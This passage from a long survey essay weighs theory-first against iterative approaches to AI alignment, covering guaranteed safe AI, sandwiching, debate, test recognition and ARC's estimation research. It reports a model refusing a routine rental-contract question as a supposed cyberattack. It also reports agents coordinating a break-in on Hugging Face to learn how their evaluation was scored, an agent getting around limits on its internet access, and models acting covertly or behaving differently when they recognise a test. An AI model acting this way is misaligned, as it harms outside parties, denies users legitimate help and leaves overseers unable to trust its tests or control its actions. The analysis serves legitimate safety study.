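Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal tools to check software on the Perseverance rover before it landed on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered design errors in the software, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect code would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

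Hatfield-Dodds considers a proof that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated about 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated than that one. He thinks the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

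This objection is strong against a general proof of harmlessness but weaker against narrower specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest proving that a synthesizer can't make certain listed pathogens, which requires no simulation of the body. The proof would not cover a pathogen nobody had thought to list.

Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily confirm that a machine matches the one in the proof. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time, because it helps most with finding proofs, while the harder work is modelling the world and measuring its current state.

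Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson was wrong to say that the approach relies on failure rates of 0%. The specification may allow a small probability of harm, and verifiers weaker than a formal proof can qualify. He is right about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, though Dickson was also responding to an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that made much stronger claims. The reply does not answer Dickson's main objection, because a proven bound of 1% on the probability of harm is no more reliable than the world model behind it.

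Other supporters answered that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. One reader who likes this style of programming thought it would work for a program's own behaviour. For example, a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But it can't show that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, unless the proof also covers that server's code.

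A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a sound approximation of human psychology, which a proof against manipulation seems to need. Another calls it "risible" to claim that such approximations could be both sound and informative, and thinks that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But monitoring would still be useful, because a guarantee depends on its assumptions and someone has to check that they still hold. In the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal's self-driving example, monitors watch for conditions the world model doesn't cover and hand control to a simpler backup system.

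Critics and supporters come closest to agreement on software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified tools, but doesn't see this as a substitute for safety work. He thinks developers who built only such tools, and no generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. ARIA's later focus on code, hardware and control systems is close to what these critics would accept.

### What impossibility theorems rule out

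Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can verify AI safety, but it rules out only a single method that works for every program. Programmers regularly prove such properties for particular programs, so a developer can avoid this limit by running only programs that were written with a proof in mind.

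The proofs about backdoors similarly show what the defender was missing. No fast defender can protect every circuit, but one can protect decision trees on random inputs. Nobody can find the cosine backdoor in the weights, but a client could have prevented it by supplying the random numbers.

The worst-case standard is relative to stated assumptions, so these theorems show that some assumptions are too weak, not that the standard is impossible to meet. Researchers can add a stronger assumption, such as access to an accurate record of training, but they then have to argue that it is true of a real model, usually from evidence rather than proof.

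Another option is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Anyone who runs the code doesn't need a guarantee about the network's weights. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition already had an exact definition and a short program. Nobody has yet rewritten a large language model this way, and the work on obfuscation gives no assurance that its weights would allow it.

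## The case for iterating on current models and its limits

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model will behave, so developers mostly learn by training one, testing it and repairing what goes wrong. The argument for relying on this has three premises:

1. Experiments correct intuitions that would otherwise mislead researchers.
2. Current models resemble later ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over.
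3. Warnings of serious failure come early enough for developers to act on them.

If all three are true, developers who keep testing and repairing will either have working methods by the time AI becomes dangerous or find out beforehand that they don't. Critics mostly accept that experiments correct intuitions, but they doubt that the lessons will carry over and that the warnings will come in time.

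### Mistakes that experiments have corrected

In 2020 an OpenAI team led by Christiano used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. As in Christiano's camera example, a second model predicted people's preferences, and the summariser was trained to score well on those predictions. Its summaries were better than those people had written for their own posts. But when the team pushed the summariser too far towards high predicted scores, its summaries became repetitive and offensive, so the team penalised it for straying too far from the way people write summaries.

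Garrabrant's argument about slightly wrong targets predicts roughly this failure, but not how much training is too much or that such a simple penalty would help.

Experiments have also uncovered problems that theorists had missed. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, gave an example in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested whether debate helps a judge find the truth, using people in place of AIs. Two debaters argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of someone who did not know it. Barnes found flaws in the rules, fixed them and tried again, until she reached one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could then ask why nobody could point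 to the mistake.

Irving says this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, is easy to write down as theory once someone has seen it. It could affect any method in which AIs help people judge AIs, and he knows of no good solution. A few rounds of experiments revealed the problem, which years of thinking about debate might have missed, but more rounds did not solve it.

### Cotra's proposal and MIRI's comments

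The two sides had their first full exchange about large language models in March 2021. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), proposed that researchers practise on models that already contained more knowledge than some of the people supervising them had. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. It had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. The problem was how people with less knowledge than the model could get its best advice and tell when they had it.

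Cotra wanted tasks with no simple score, such as giving health advice. Nobody can write a formula for good health advice, and raters may not recognise the best answer. A Go program, by contrast, can train on wins and losses, so nobody has to judge its moves.

Her most concrete suggestion was "sandwiching", which places a model between people who are better at a task than it is and people who are worse. For example, researchers might first train a coding model with feedback from expert engineers, then try to match the result using feedback from people who can't code. The non-coders could split the work among themselves, use other models as assistants or have the model explain its code in simpler terms. The experts would only help to check how well this second round of training had worked. Their check gives researchers an independent way to find out whether the non-coders were fooled, which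 alignment research usually lacks.

Cotra thought it plausible that no method could meet Christiano's worst-case standard but that some method would work for the ways models actually learn. Theorists who assume the worst about how a model generalises would never find that method. She also wanted researchers to first encounter deception in models too weak to do catastrophic harm. She conceded that her projects were not designed to expose a clever model that behaved well until it could safely misbehave. But she expected smaller versions of this behaviour to appear earlier, and thought experimenters would have a decent chance of learning from them.

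Yudkowsky's comments on a draft were friendlier than she had expected. He wanted more work like the summarisation project and said MIRI might even pay for it if other funders did not. But he cared most about understanding the model's inner workings. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. He thought everyone would die if a far more capable AI were equally opaque. Tools for reading a model's internals might provide a few warnings, but he expected companies in a race to ignore them, and the warnings to stop once a model could hide its thoughts from the tools.

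Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about what successful sandwiching would show. If the same techniques worked for supervisors at several levels of ability, Cotra saw no particular reason for them to fail when a model went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. Yudkowsky listed conditions that might be true in the experiment and false afterwards. The AI might have been too weak to model human psychology in detail, the researchers might have optimised only gently, or the model might have faced the same kinds of situation in testing as in training. He wanted researchers to name five such conditions whenever they published a success. Few do, but it is a good demand because it breaks the claim that current models resemble later ones into separate claims that people can check.

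Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, worried that people told to make models useful would spend most of their time on product engineering. He preferred to ask them directly for models that answer honestly. Cotra replied that this would attract work on lies that people can already spot. Hubinger accepted the point but still expected a lot of useless engineering.

A reader of the published version gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve sandwiching in a general way without major new concepts. Cotra answered that little work had been done on the problem yet, so it might be anywhere from fairly easy to very hard. The reader replied that people have faced very similar problems for centuries. The reader gave the example of a business owner who knows no law and has to work with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, and said that owners who know the law still tend to get better contracts.

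### Wentworth's two arguments

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth agrees that designing, testing and repairing works in most fields, but argues against relying on it for alignment. He reasons that if developers can see alignment problems and fix them one by one, people will probably survive regardless of what safety researchers do. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds in which this process fails, and he argues that people who want to reduce the risk should work on those.

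One reader called this a false dichotomy, since whether iteration succeeds may depend on how much of it people do. Wentworth replied that such cases are too rare to matter. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if ordinary commercial engineering fell just short of what alignment needs and extra research on RLHF made up the difference.

It may not be so unlikely that extra rounds of testing and repair would make the difference between failure and success. Suppose alignment takes between 1 and 10,000 rounds, with each tenfold range equally likely. Doubling the number of rounds researchers complete then raises the chance of success by log₁₀(2)/4, or about 7.5 percentage points, provided that the original and doubled numbers both lie within that range. This is a large benefit for any research programme.

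Wentworth had also said that relying on iteration would fail with probability close to 1. As the reader noticed, this means he gives hardly any weight to the easy worlds either. His advice then depends on his pessimism about iteration, and the argument about which worlds to work on adds little.

Wentworth's other argument gives reasons for that pessimism. He describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. They fix some bugs, but they also find that a program can fail without reporting it, so the dashboard improves while customers' experience keeps getting worse. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters. Even in a weak model with no intention to deceive, he argues, it fixes some faults but makes the others harder to see, so nobody can repair them.

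The summarisation project is only a partial counterexample. Overtraining produced obviously bad summaries because the model that predicted people's preferences made errors. Wentworth worries about mistakes that people themselves make, which looking at the outputs again would not reveal.

Some faults go unnoticed even when nobody hides them. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a man who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works perfectly in every test, and he shares the plans online without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the harm became clear only after decades of widespread use.

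Asking another AI what to look for doesn't necessarily help. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which adviser is right, and hearing them debate would not help him much.

Wentworth borrows his last example from Christiano. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. But helping Bob decide whether to vote for Alice can't be learned this way, because no quick result shows whether Bob decided well. A company that trains AI by trial and error will therefore improve faster at persuasion than at giving good advice.

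Readers also defended iteration by distinguishing between waiting for failures in products and building experiments that provoke them. They argued that Wentworth's examples count mainly against waiting. They added that people can restate a problem so that they can iterate on it. ARC did this on paper for ELK, with outsiders proposing schemes and ARC replying with counterexamples.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with a moderately powerful AI that is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, in situations that resemble its training, and work carefully from there to one that accepts correction everywhere. The author calls the discussion "somewhat rambling and unsatisfying" and thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

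### When models surpass their judges

Irving objects that iteration relies on people being able to correct the models. While models are worse than people at a task, people can usually tell good work from bad and adjust the training. Once models are better, people lose this ability, and the models increasingly supply the judgements used to train them and their successors. He told 80,000 Hours that none of the companies' data comes from after this change.

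Irving illustrates this with the game of Go. A program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a decent amateur player, noticed that playing too many games against beginners made him worse. By analogy, a model that trains against human judges for long enough will learn what gets past them.

This also suggests how to study the problem early. Researchers can train a Go program against a weak opponent and then test it against a strong one, which is essentially sandwiching. They can see how fast the bad habits appear and which training methods delay them. But this check requires a stronger player, and there won't be an equivalent once AI surpasses the best human judges.

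Irving also doubts that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model that answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist remarks. When the team then trained it to write poetry too, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Irving allows that more capable models may generalise better. But when he recently asked Anthropic's Claude Fable a mundane question about his rental contract, it refused, treating the request as a possible cyberattack.

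Irving has disagreed with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, about this since 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Some later experiments support Amodei's view. OpenAI found that training on a range of good behaviour improved a model's behaviour elsewhere. In other experiments, a model trained to write insecure code began to praise dictators. Both results suggest that a model's traits are linked, so training can spread good behaviour or bad. Irving finds this somewhat hopeful, but he thinks nobody understands the links well enough to predict what much heavier training would do to them.

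Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, has given another reason for optimism. He has said that models mostly train on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month. Taking over the world in that time is not a workable strategy, so training would not teach it. Irving thinks this is completely wrong, because a plan that takes years may consist of parts that each take less than a week. A model could draw up the plan in one week and carry out each part with skills it learned on short tasks.

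Experiments on current models may also be unable to show the failures that matter. People can debate for hours, but today's models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges. A superhuman debater would not have this weakness, so a good result with current models is weak evidence of how one would behave. Irving thinks companies trust experiments because that approach has worked in machine learning for decades. He accepts that they may be right, but would like the field to bet on theory too.

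### Rehearsing dangerous failures

In December 2022 Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, discussed how much researchers could learn in advance. Alfour thought alignment research gets poor feedback because its main concepts are abstract, people can't agree on them, and methods that work in a laboratory may fail when a model acts in the outside world. For example, a model might start keeping notes on the internet. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to read a network's internals, would miss those notes.

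Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study it in the laboratory first and measure whether their remedies worked. He put the chance that they could study deceptive alignment the same way, if it turned out to be a problem, at over 50%. He added that most methods can also be tested in their own ways along the way. For example, if a method requires people to understand a model's internals, they can check whether they understand those of a harmless model. He thought researchers should look for methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic.

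Alfour described a scenario in which such a method fails. People and a supervising AI can judge plans that run for a day, but the planning AI learns to think years ahead. It proposes a plan that does harm much later, and the supervisors approve it. Christiano asked how the planner would acquire this skill, because whatever taught the planner could probably teach the supervisor too. In his scheme, the planner and supervisor are two parts of one network and see the same data. Alfour suggested that the planner would learn new ways of thinking from the real world, but Christiano thought this left out the step that mattered.

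His reply works against stories that rely on a vague sudden change, but it does less to answer the problem Barnes found, in which an honest debater with the same abilities as the liar still can't show the judge where the mistake is.

Christiano also described a gap in his own position. Training with human raters might eliminate the attempts to seize power that people can recognise, leaving only those they can't. Failures would then begin once models slightly exceeded human ability, after years of reassuring results. Irving has a similar worry, although Christiano is much more optimistic about experiments.

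Christiano thought the leading companies would slow down if they saw a laboratory demonstration in which overseers correct an AI whenever it cheats, and it behaves well until it is capable enough to disable them, then does so without ever having tried and failed. He expected evidence of danger to cause delays of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical bad case. Alfour doubted that companies would care about bad behaviour in a laboratory, and he expected a capable AI to avoid bad behaviour in the real world until it could succeed.

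### What a clean test record shows

Even a very good test record leaves room for many failures. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 independent tasks and see none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a record this clean is

(1 − p)^10,000.

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^10,000. This equals 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Testers who see no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would still produce about 30,000 failures.

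Lowering the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses would require about 300 million tests without a failure. A company might manage this for short chatbot answers, but not for tasks that each take an agent a week. Strictly speaking, each repair also restarts the count, because the repaired model may fail in new ways.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. A model that always recognised a test and misbehaved only outside tests would pass all 10,000, however often it failed in use. If it recognised a share q of the tests and behaved well in those, only the remaining tests would count, and the limit would become

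3 / (10,000 × (1 − q)).

When the model recognises 20% of the tests (q = 20%), the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.04%, which hardly matters. When q is 99%, only 100 tests count and the limit is 3%, or up to three million failures in 100 million uses. When the model recognises every test, the tests set no limit on its failure rate.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. They measured this from the model's written reasoning, so the figure is only a rough guide to q. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or suspect one where there is none. Recognising a test also doesn't mean that a model would behave worse elsewhere.

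In the same research, Apollo and OpenAI tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In tests across more than 180 environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is an impressive result for a method that developers can apply today. But they also found that o3 acted covertly less often when its reasoning described the situation as a test of its alignment, so part of the improvement may come from recognising tests.

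Experimenters found and measured this problem themselves, which supports the claim that experiments correct mistakes. The finding also shows that a later model's clean record can be weaker evidence than an earlier model's, even on the same tests.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

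Supporters of iteration can point out that this serious warning came from systems still far from able to take over anything. Investigators could study the agents' messages and reasoning afterwards. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

The incident is awkward for them too, because failures in testing are supposed to be safe, and this one harmed an outside company. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent in a training run again got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident that it had additional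 safeguards.

The August pauses lasted weeks, far shorter than the delays Christiano had expected clear evidence of danger to cause. The September pause could last longer, because OpenAI made its end depend on safeguards and gave no date.

At the end of September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a major launch, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. This is the best recent example of testing that caught a failure before release. OpenAI could act on the failure without assuming that the tests resembled real use, but it would have needed that assumption to treat a clean record as evidence of safety.

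However, withholding a model does not repair it. If OpenAI trains the next version until it passes the same tests, it may fix the fault, or it may end up like the executive with the dashboard. New tests that were not used in training would help show which had happened, as long as the model does not recognise them. The decision also protected only customers, because the model already existed inside the company, where both earlier incidents had begun.

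### A reversal in interpretability

Work on real models has also led to dead ends. From about 2023, many interpretability researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They hoped each feature would correspond to something people understand, such as a city or a lie, so that they could tell which concepts the model was using.

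In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tested sparse autoencoder features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Linear probes, the simple classifiers that other researchers had used on ELK, did better, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year it described a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. Reverse-engineering a whole network is no longer their main aim.

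Iteration worked here as its defenders say it does, since a fair comparison ended a popular line of work within a few years. But linear probes are much older than sparse autoencoders, so researchers could have made the comparison sooner. Much of the earlier enthusiasm came from features that looked meaningful to the researchers who inspected them, and Wentworth had warned against trusting that kind of judgement. The new approach also gives up much of what Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2021, because a probe can flag a harmful request without showing what the model does with it.

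In December 2024, Wentworth made the broader charge that most alignment researchers choose problems on which they can make progress and avoid the ones that matter. He compared them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some toy results and stays, so over time the field fills up with people like him.

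The story explains how a field could drift towards easy problems without anyone intending it. It is weaker as evidence that this has happened, because its premises include that Alice was right to give up and that Bob's results lead nowhere. One critic called the story massively overconfident about ELK and debate. Barnes's experiments, which were small and tangible like Bob's, uncovered the obstacle that Irving now considers one of the hardest.

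In 2021, Cotra had already warned that commercial incentives would push researchers towards the easiest tasks, and she wanted them to choose tasks where it was least obvious how to get a model's best work. She also thought it an advantage that most of the work would need only ordinary engineering, directed by a few people with good research taste, because many more people could then take part. But this arrangement would leave the choice of problem, which is what Wentworth complains about, to those few people.

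## Slow visible output and the record of the Alignment Research Center

Critics of theory-first research often complain that its organisations publish few papers, that no AI company relies on a method they invented, and that outsiders can't tell whether their plans make sense. The last complaint is the most serious, because people can wait years for papers if they have some other way to tell whether the research is progressing. A visitor to ARC recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. Since ARC's founding in 2021, the visitor had been curious about what its researchers were doing.

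### MIRI's closed research

MIRI made its work almost impossible to assess in 2018, when it announced that it would keep new results private by default. It feared that some results would help others build more capable AI sooner, and it wanted its researchers to follow ideas without justifying each one to outsiders. At the end of 2020 it reported that its main research push, begun three years earlier, had largely failed. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort, and MIRI later turned to policy and public warnings.

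MIRI admitted its failure more plainly than most organisations do, but it had kept the work private, so other researchers couldn't find out whether its ideas were wrong, too hard or merely unfinished. The failure is therefore weak evidence about theoretical work in general, and researchers learned less from it than they would have if the work had been public.

### Presuming independence

ARC has published much more of its reasoning. Its programme grew out of *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The paper starts from a habit of mathematicians, who estimate the chance of two things both happening by multiplying their probabilities when they know no reason why the two should be connected.

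A heuristic argument improves an estimate without proving it, and a later argument may revise the estimate again. For example, a quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6, so a first guess is that 1/24 are divisible by both. Someone could improve this guess by pointing out that every number in either group is even. Half of even numbers are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so the new estimate is that a sixth of even numbers, or 1/12 of all whole numbers, are divisible by both, which is the true share.

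Unlike proofs, heuristic arguments have no formal language in which a computer can check them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether a general procedure could take a mathematical quantity and a list of such arguments and return a sensible estimate. They left the question open, but an appendix to their paper introduced cumulant propagation, a method that became important four years later.

ARC hopes to use such estimates to find out how often a neural network would do something terrible. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested early methods on small language models, trying to estimate the probability that a model would produce a particular word so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never show it. One group of methods searched for inputs that made the word more likely, then corrected for sampling those inputs more often than they would normally occur. The other fitted a simple distribution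 to the model's internal activity and extended it beyond the observed values. Both did better than plain sampling, but searching for inputs did best.

This result is useful but somewhat awkward for ARC. The extrapolation methods are closer to its later work, and they did worse than searching for inputs on trained models, which are the ones that matter. Searching also has an obvious limit in the case ARC fears, where a model misbehaves only on inputs that nobody knows how to find.

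### The matching sampling principle

For its first few years, ARC had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the standard that an estimate should do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. Neyman and his colleagues had been testing this standard on small problems, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets it out.

The post begins with a simple plan for training a safe model. Developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, for instance by having many copies of a current model investigate each output at length. They then search for inputs that lead the model to cause catastrophes, and train it to cause fewer. Even with a perfect detector, they would need to know how often catastrophes happen, and sampling is impractical when they are rare.

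Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions are all true, that each is true for one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The chance of an alarm is then

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

Sampling inputs until an alarm goes off takes about 10^18 inputs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead estimate the probability of each separately, using about a million inputs per condition, or three million in total, and multiply the results.

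Three million trials give only a rough estimate. A condition with a one-in-a-million chance has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million trials, so about three times in four, at least one of the three conditions would never appear and the estimated product would be zero. With 100 million trials for each condition, the error in the product would typically be about 17%, and the total of 300 million trials would still be far fewer than 10^18.

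The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If all three hold whenever the model deceives its overseers, the real chance could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation that left out the deception would make the model look much safer than it is.

ARC therefore wants estimates that are "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word, but a mechanistic estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis of a program suggests that its average output is 0, and someone then runs it on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Estimating from the sample would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for the checked inputs and keep the average of 0 for the rest, which gives 100/2^n, or almost 0. It would change only if someone found a reason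 why the outputs were all 1. This strictness matters, odd as it looks, because a deceptive model also gives good answers on every input that anyone tries.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such caution need not cost accuracy. For any design of network there should be an estimator, and for any particular network of that design an explanation not much longer than the network's own list of weights. Given the explanation, the estimator should take no longer than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, and its error should satisfy

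average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output.

For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator gets the time needed for 10,000 runs. Its typical error must be at most 1% of the ordinary spread of the outputs, the same accuracy that 10,000 samples would achieve.

The outer averages in the formula reflect ARC's requirement that the estimator give good answers on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, such as a chess program's chance of winning from each of many positions. If the estimator had to answer only one question, the "explanation" could simply contain the answer.

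*Competing with sampling* gives an example of why the conjecture might be true. A circuit takes 100 bits and should output 1 50% of the time, but does so only 49% of the time. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 samples. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work. More generally, ARC reasons that an estimator that does worse than sampling must be missing some structure that an explanation could supply.

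An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so under a stronger version of the principle, a second process can build the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training takes. This would double the cost of training. ARC considers that a small cost for avoiding catastrophe, but a company racing its competitors might disagree.

### Cumulant propagation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the principle so far. It concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, then applies a simple function to each result, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues draw the weights at random and estimate the network's average output over random inputs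 without running it on any input.

They do this by tracking cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. For two quantities X and Y,

average of XY = (average of X × average of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

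To presume independence is to drop the covariance. Tracking higher cumulants corrects that presumption a little at a time. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K, and write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and everything else is zero.
2. Carry the cumulants through the multiplication by the weights. This step adds no error, because multiplying and adding change cumulants in an exactly known way.
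3. Carry them through the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Here the method approximates the function by a series of polynomials suited to bell curves, and ignores cumulants above order K.
4. Repeat for each layer, and report the estimated average at the end.

With the weights in the paper, each number entering the first function follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of about 2. The function replaces negative values with zero, which raises the average to 1/√π, or about 0.56. The next table of weights combines these averages into a different average for each unit of the next layer, and the process repeats through to the output.

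The obvious version of this method leaves an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. In a layer of 256 units, the covariance of two different units is typically around 1/√256, or 1/16. The series in the third step uses powers of this number (1/16, 1/256, 1/4,096), so cutting it short adds little error. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1, and powers of 1 do not shrink. Wu and colleagues found this problem by analysing the error on paper, and fixed it by separately calculating the terms in which a unit appears more than once. For odd K they also had to track one extra number from the next order up. When they removed these corrections as a test, the error stopped falling as the network got wider. With them, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width, so doubling the width with K = 3 cuts it to an eighth.

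### The measured gains

For a network of fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n². Ignoring constants, this is faster by a factor of n. Their proof covers polynomial activation functions rather than the usual one, though they expect it to extend to others.

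Proofs of this kind can hide large constants, as Koblitz and Menezes found in cryptography, so the measurements matter. Wu and colleagues ran their algorithms on networks up to 256 units wide and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. Measured in arithmetic operations, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version (K = 4) did worse than sampling. They conjecture that the squared error grows with depth L roughly as (L/n)^K. If so, going from four layers to eight with K = 4 multiplies the squared error by 16, and the calculation also gets longer.

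The method does particularly well on rare events. In one test, the network ended in a switch that turned on only when a number exceeded 3, and the task was to estimate how often this happened. The computing budget would have allowed 5,695 samples. When the true probability is below 1 in 5,695, sampling is worse than guessing zero, because its expected error is larger than the probability itself. The new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, a hundred times lower. It still beat every alternative tested at probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

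This is a real result, and the networks are not absurdly small, but counting operations makes the method look faster than it currently is. ARC's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one tiny network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

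The bigger limitation is that the networks were untrained. In a random network, the low-order cumulants carry most of the information, so the method can ignore the rest. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would then ignore what the network had learned. ARC compares its result to part of the "base case" in a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if ARC could also update its estimate after each step of training, it would end up with an estimate for the trained model. ARC expects this update, the "inductive step", to be much harder.

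The result suggests that ARC was slow because it lacked a sharp target. ARC had described cumulant propagation in an appendix in 2022, and other researchers had used formulas for averages and variances in this way since at least 1999. ARC credits the decision to compete with sampling for the details that made the method accurate. With that target, it turned an old idea into a theorem and a working program in about a year. This is encouraging about ARC now, but it also means that critics who saw no way to measure its earlier progress had a point.

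### What is still missing

In 2026, one of ARC's researchers, speaking for himself, published a list of what the full plan needs. The list shows how much of the plan the random-network result covers.

| What ARC needs | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a description of the computation | Better than sampling for wide random networks and several other random problems |
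| Ways to find learned structure and use it in an estimate | No non-trivial case fully understood |
| A treatment of real-world data | Little concrete work, but now a set of bounded technical questions |
| A mathematical statement of what to align the model to | Very little recent work |
| A test for good results reached for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

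The missing test, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, would catch the tampered camera in ELK's diamond example. The researcher could not say even roughly how it would work, and did not think anyone else at ARC could explain it either.

He also says that the most neglected part of the agenda is stating what to align AI to. He prefers an AI that helps people stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions for them to judge later without manipulating their judgement. He suspects that ARC's tools could train a model to do this if they worked at all, but he expects it to be years before anyone can test the idea.

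### Matolcsi's objections

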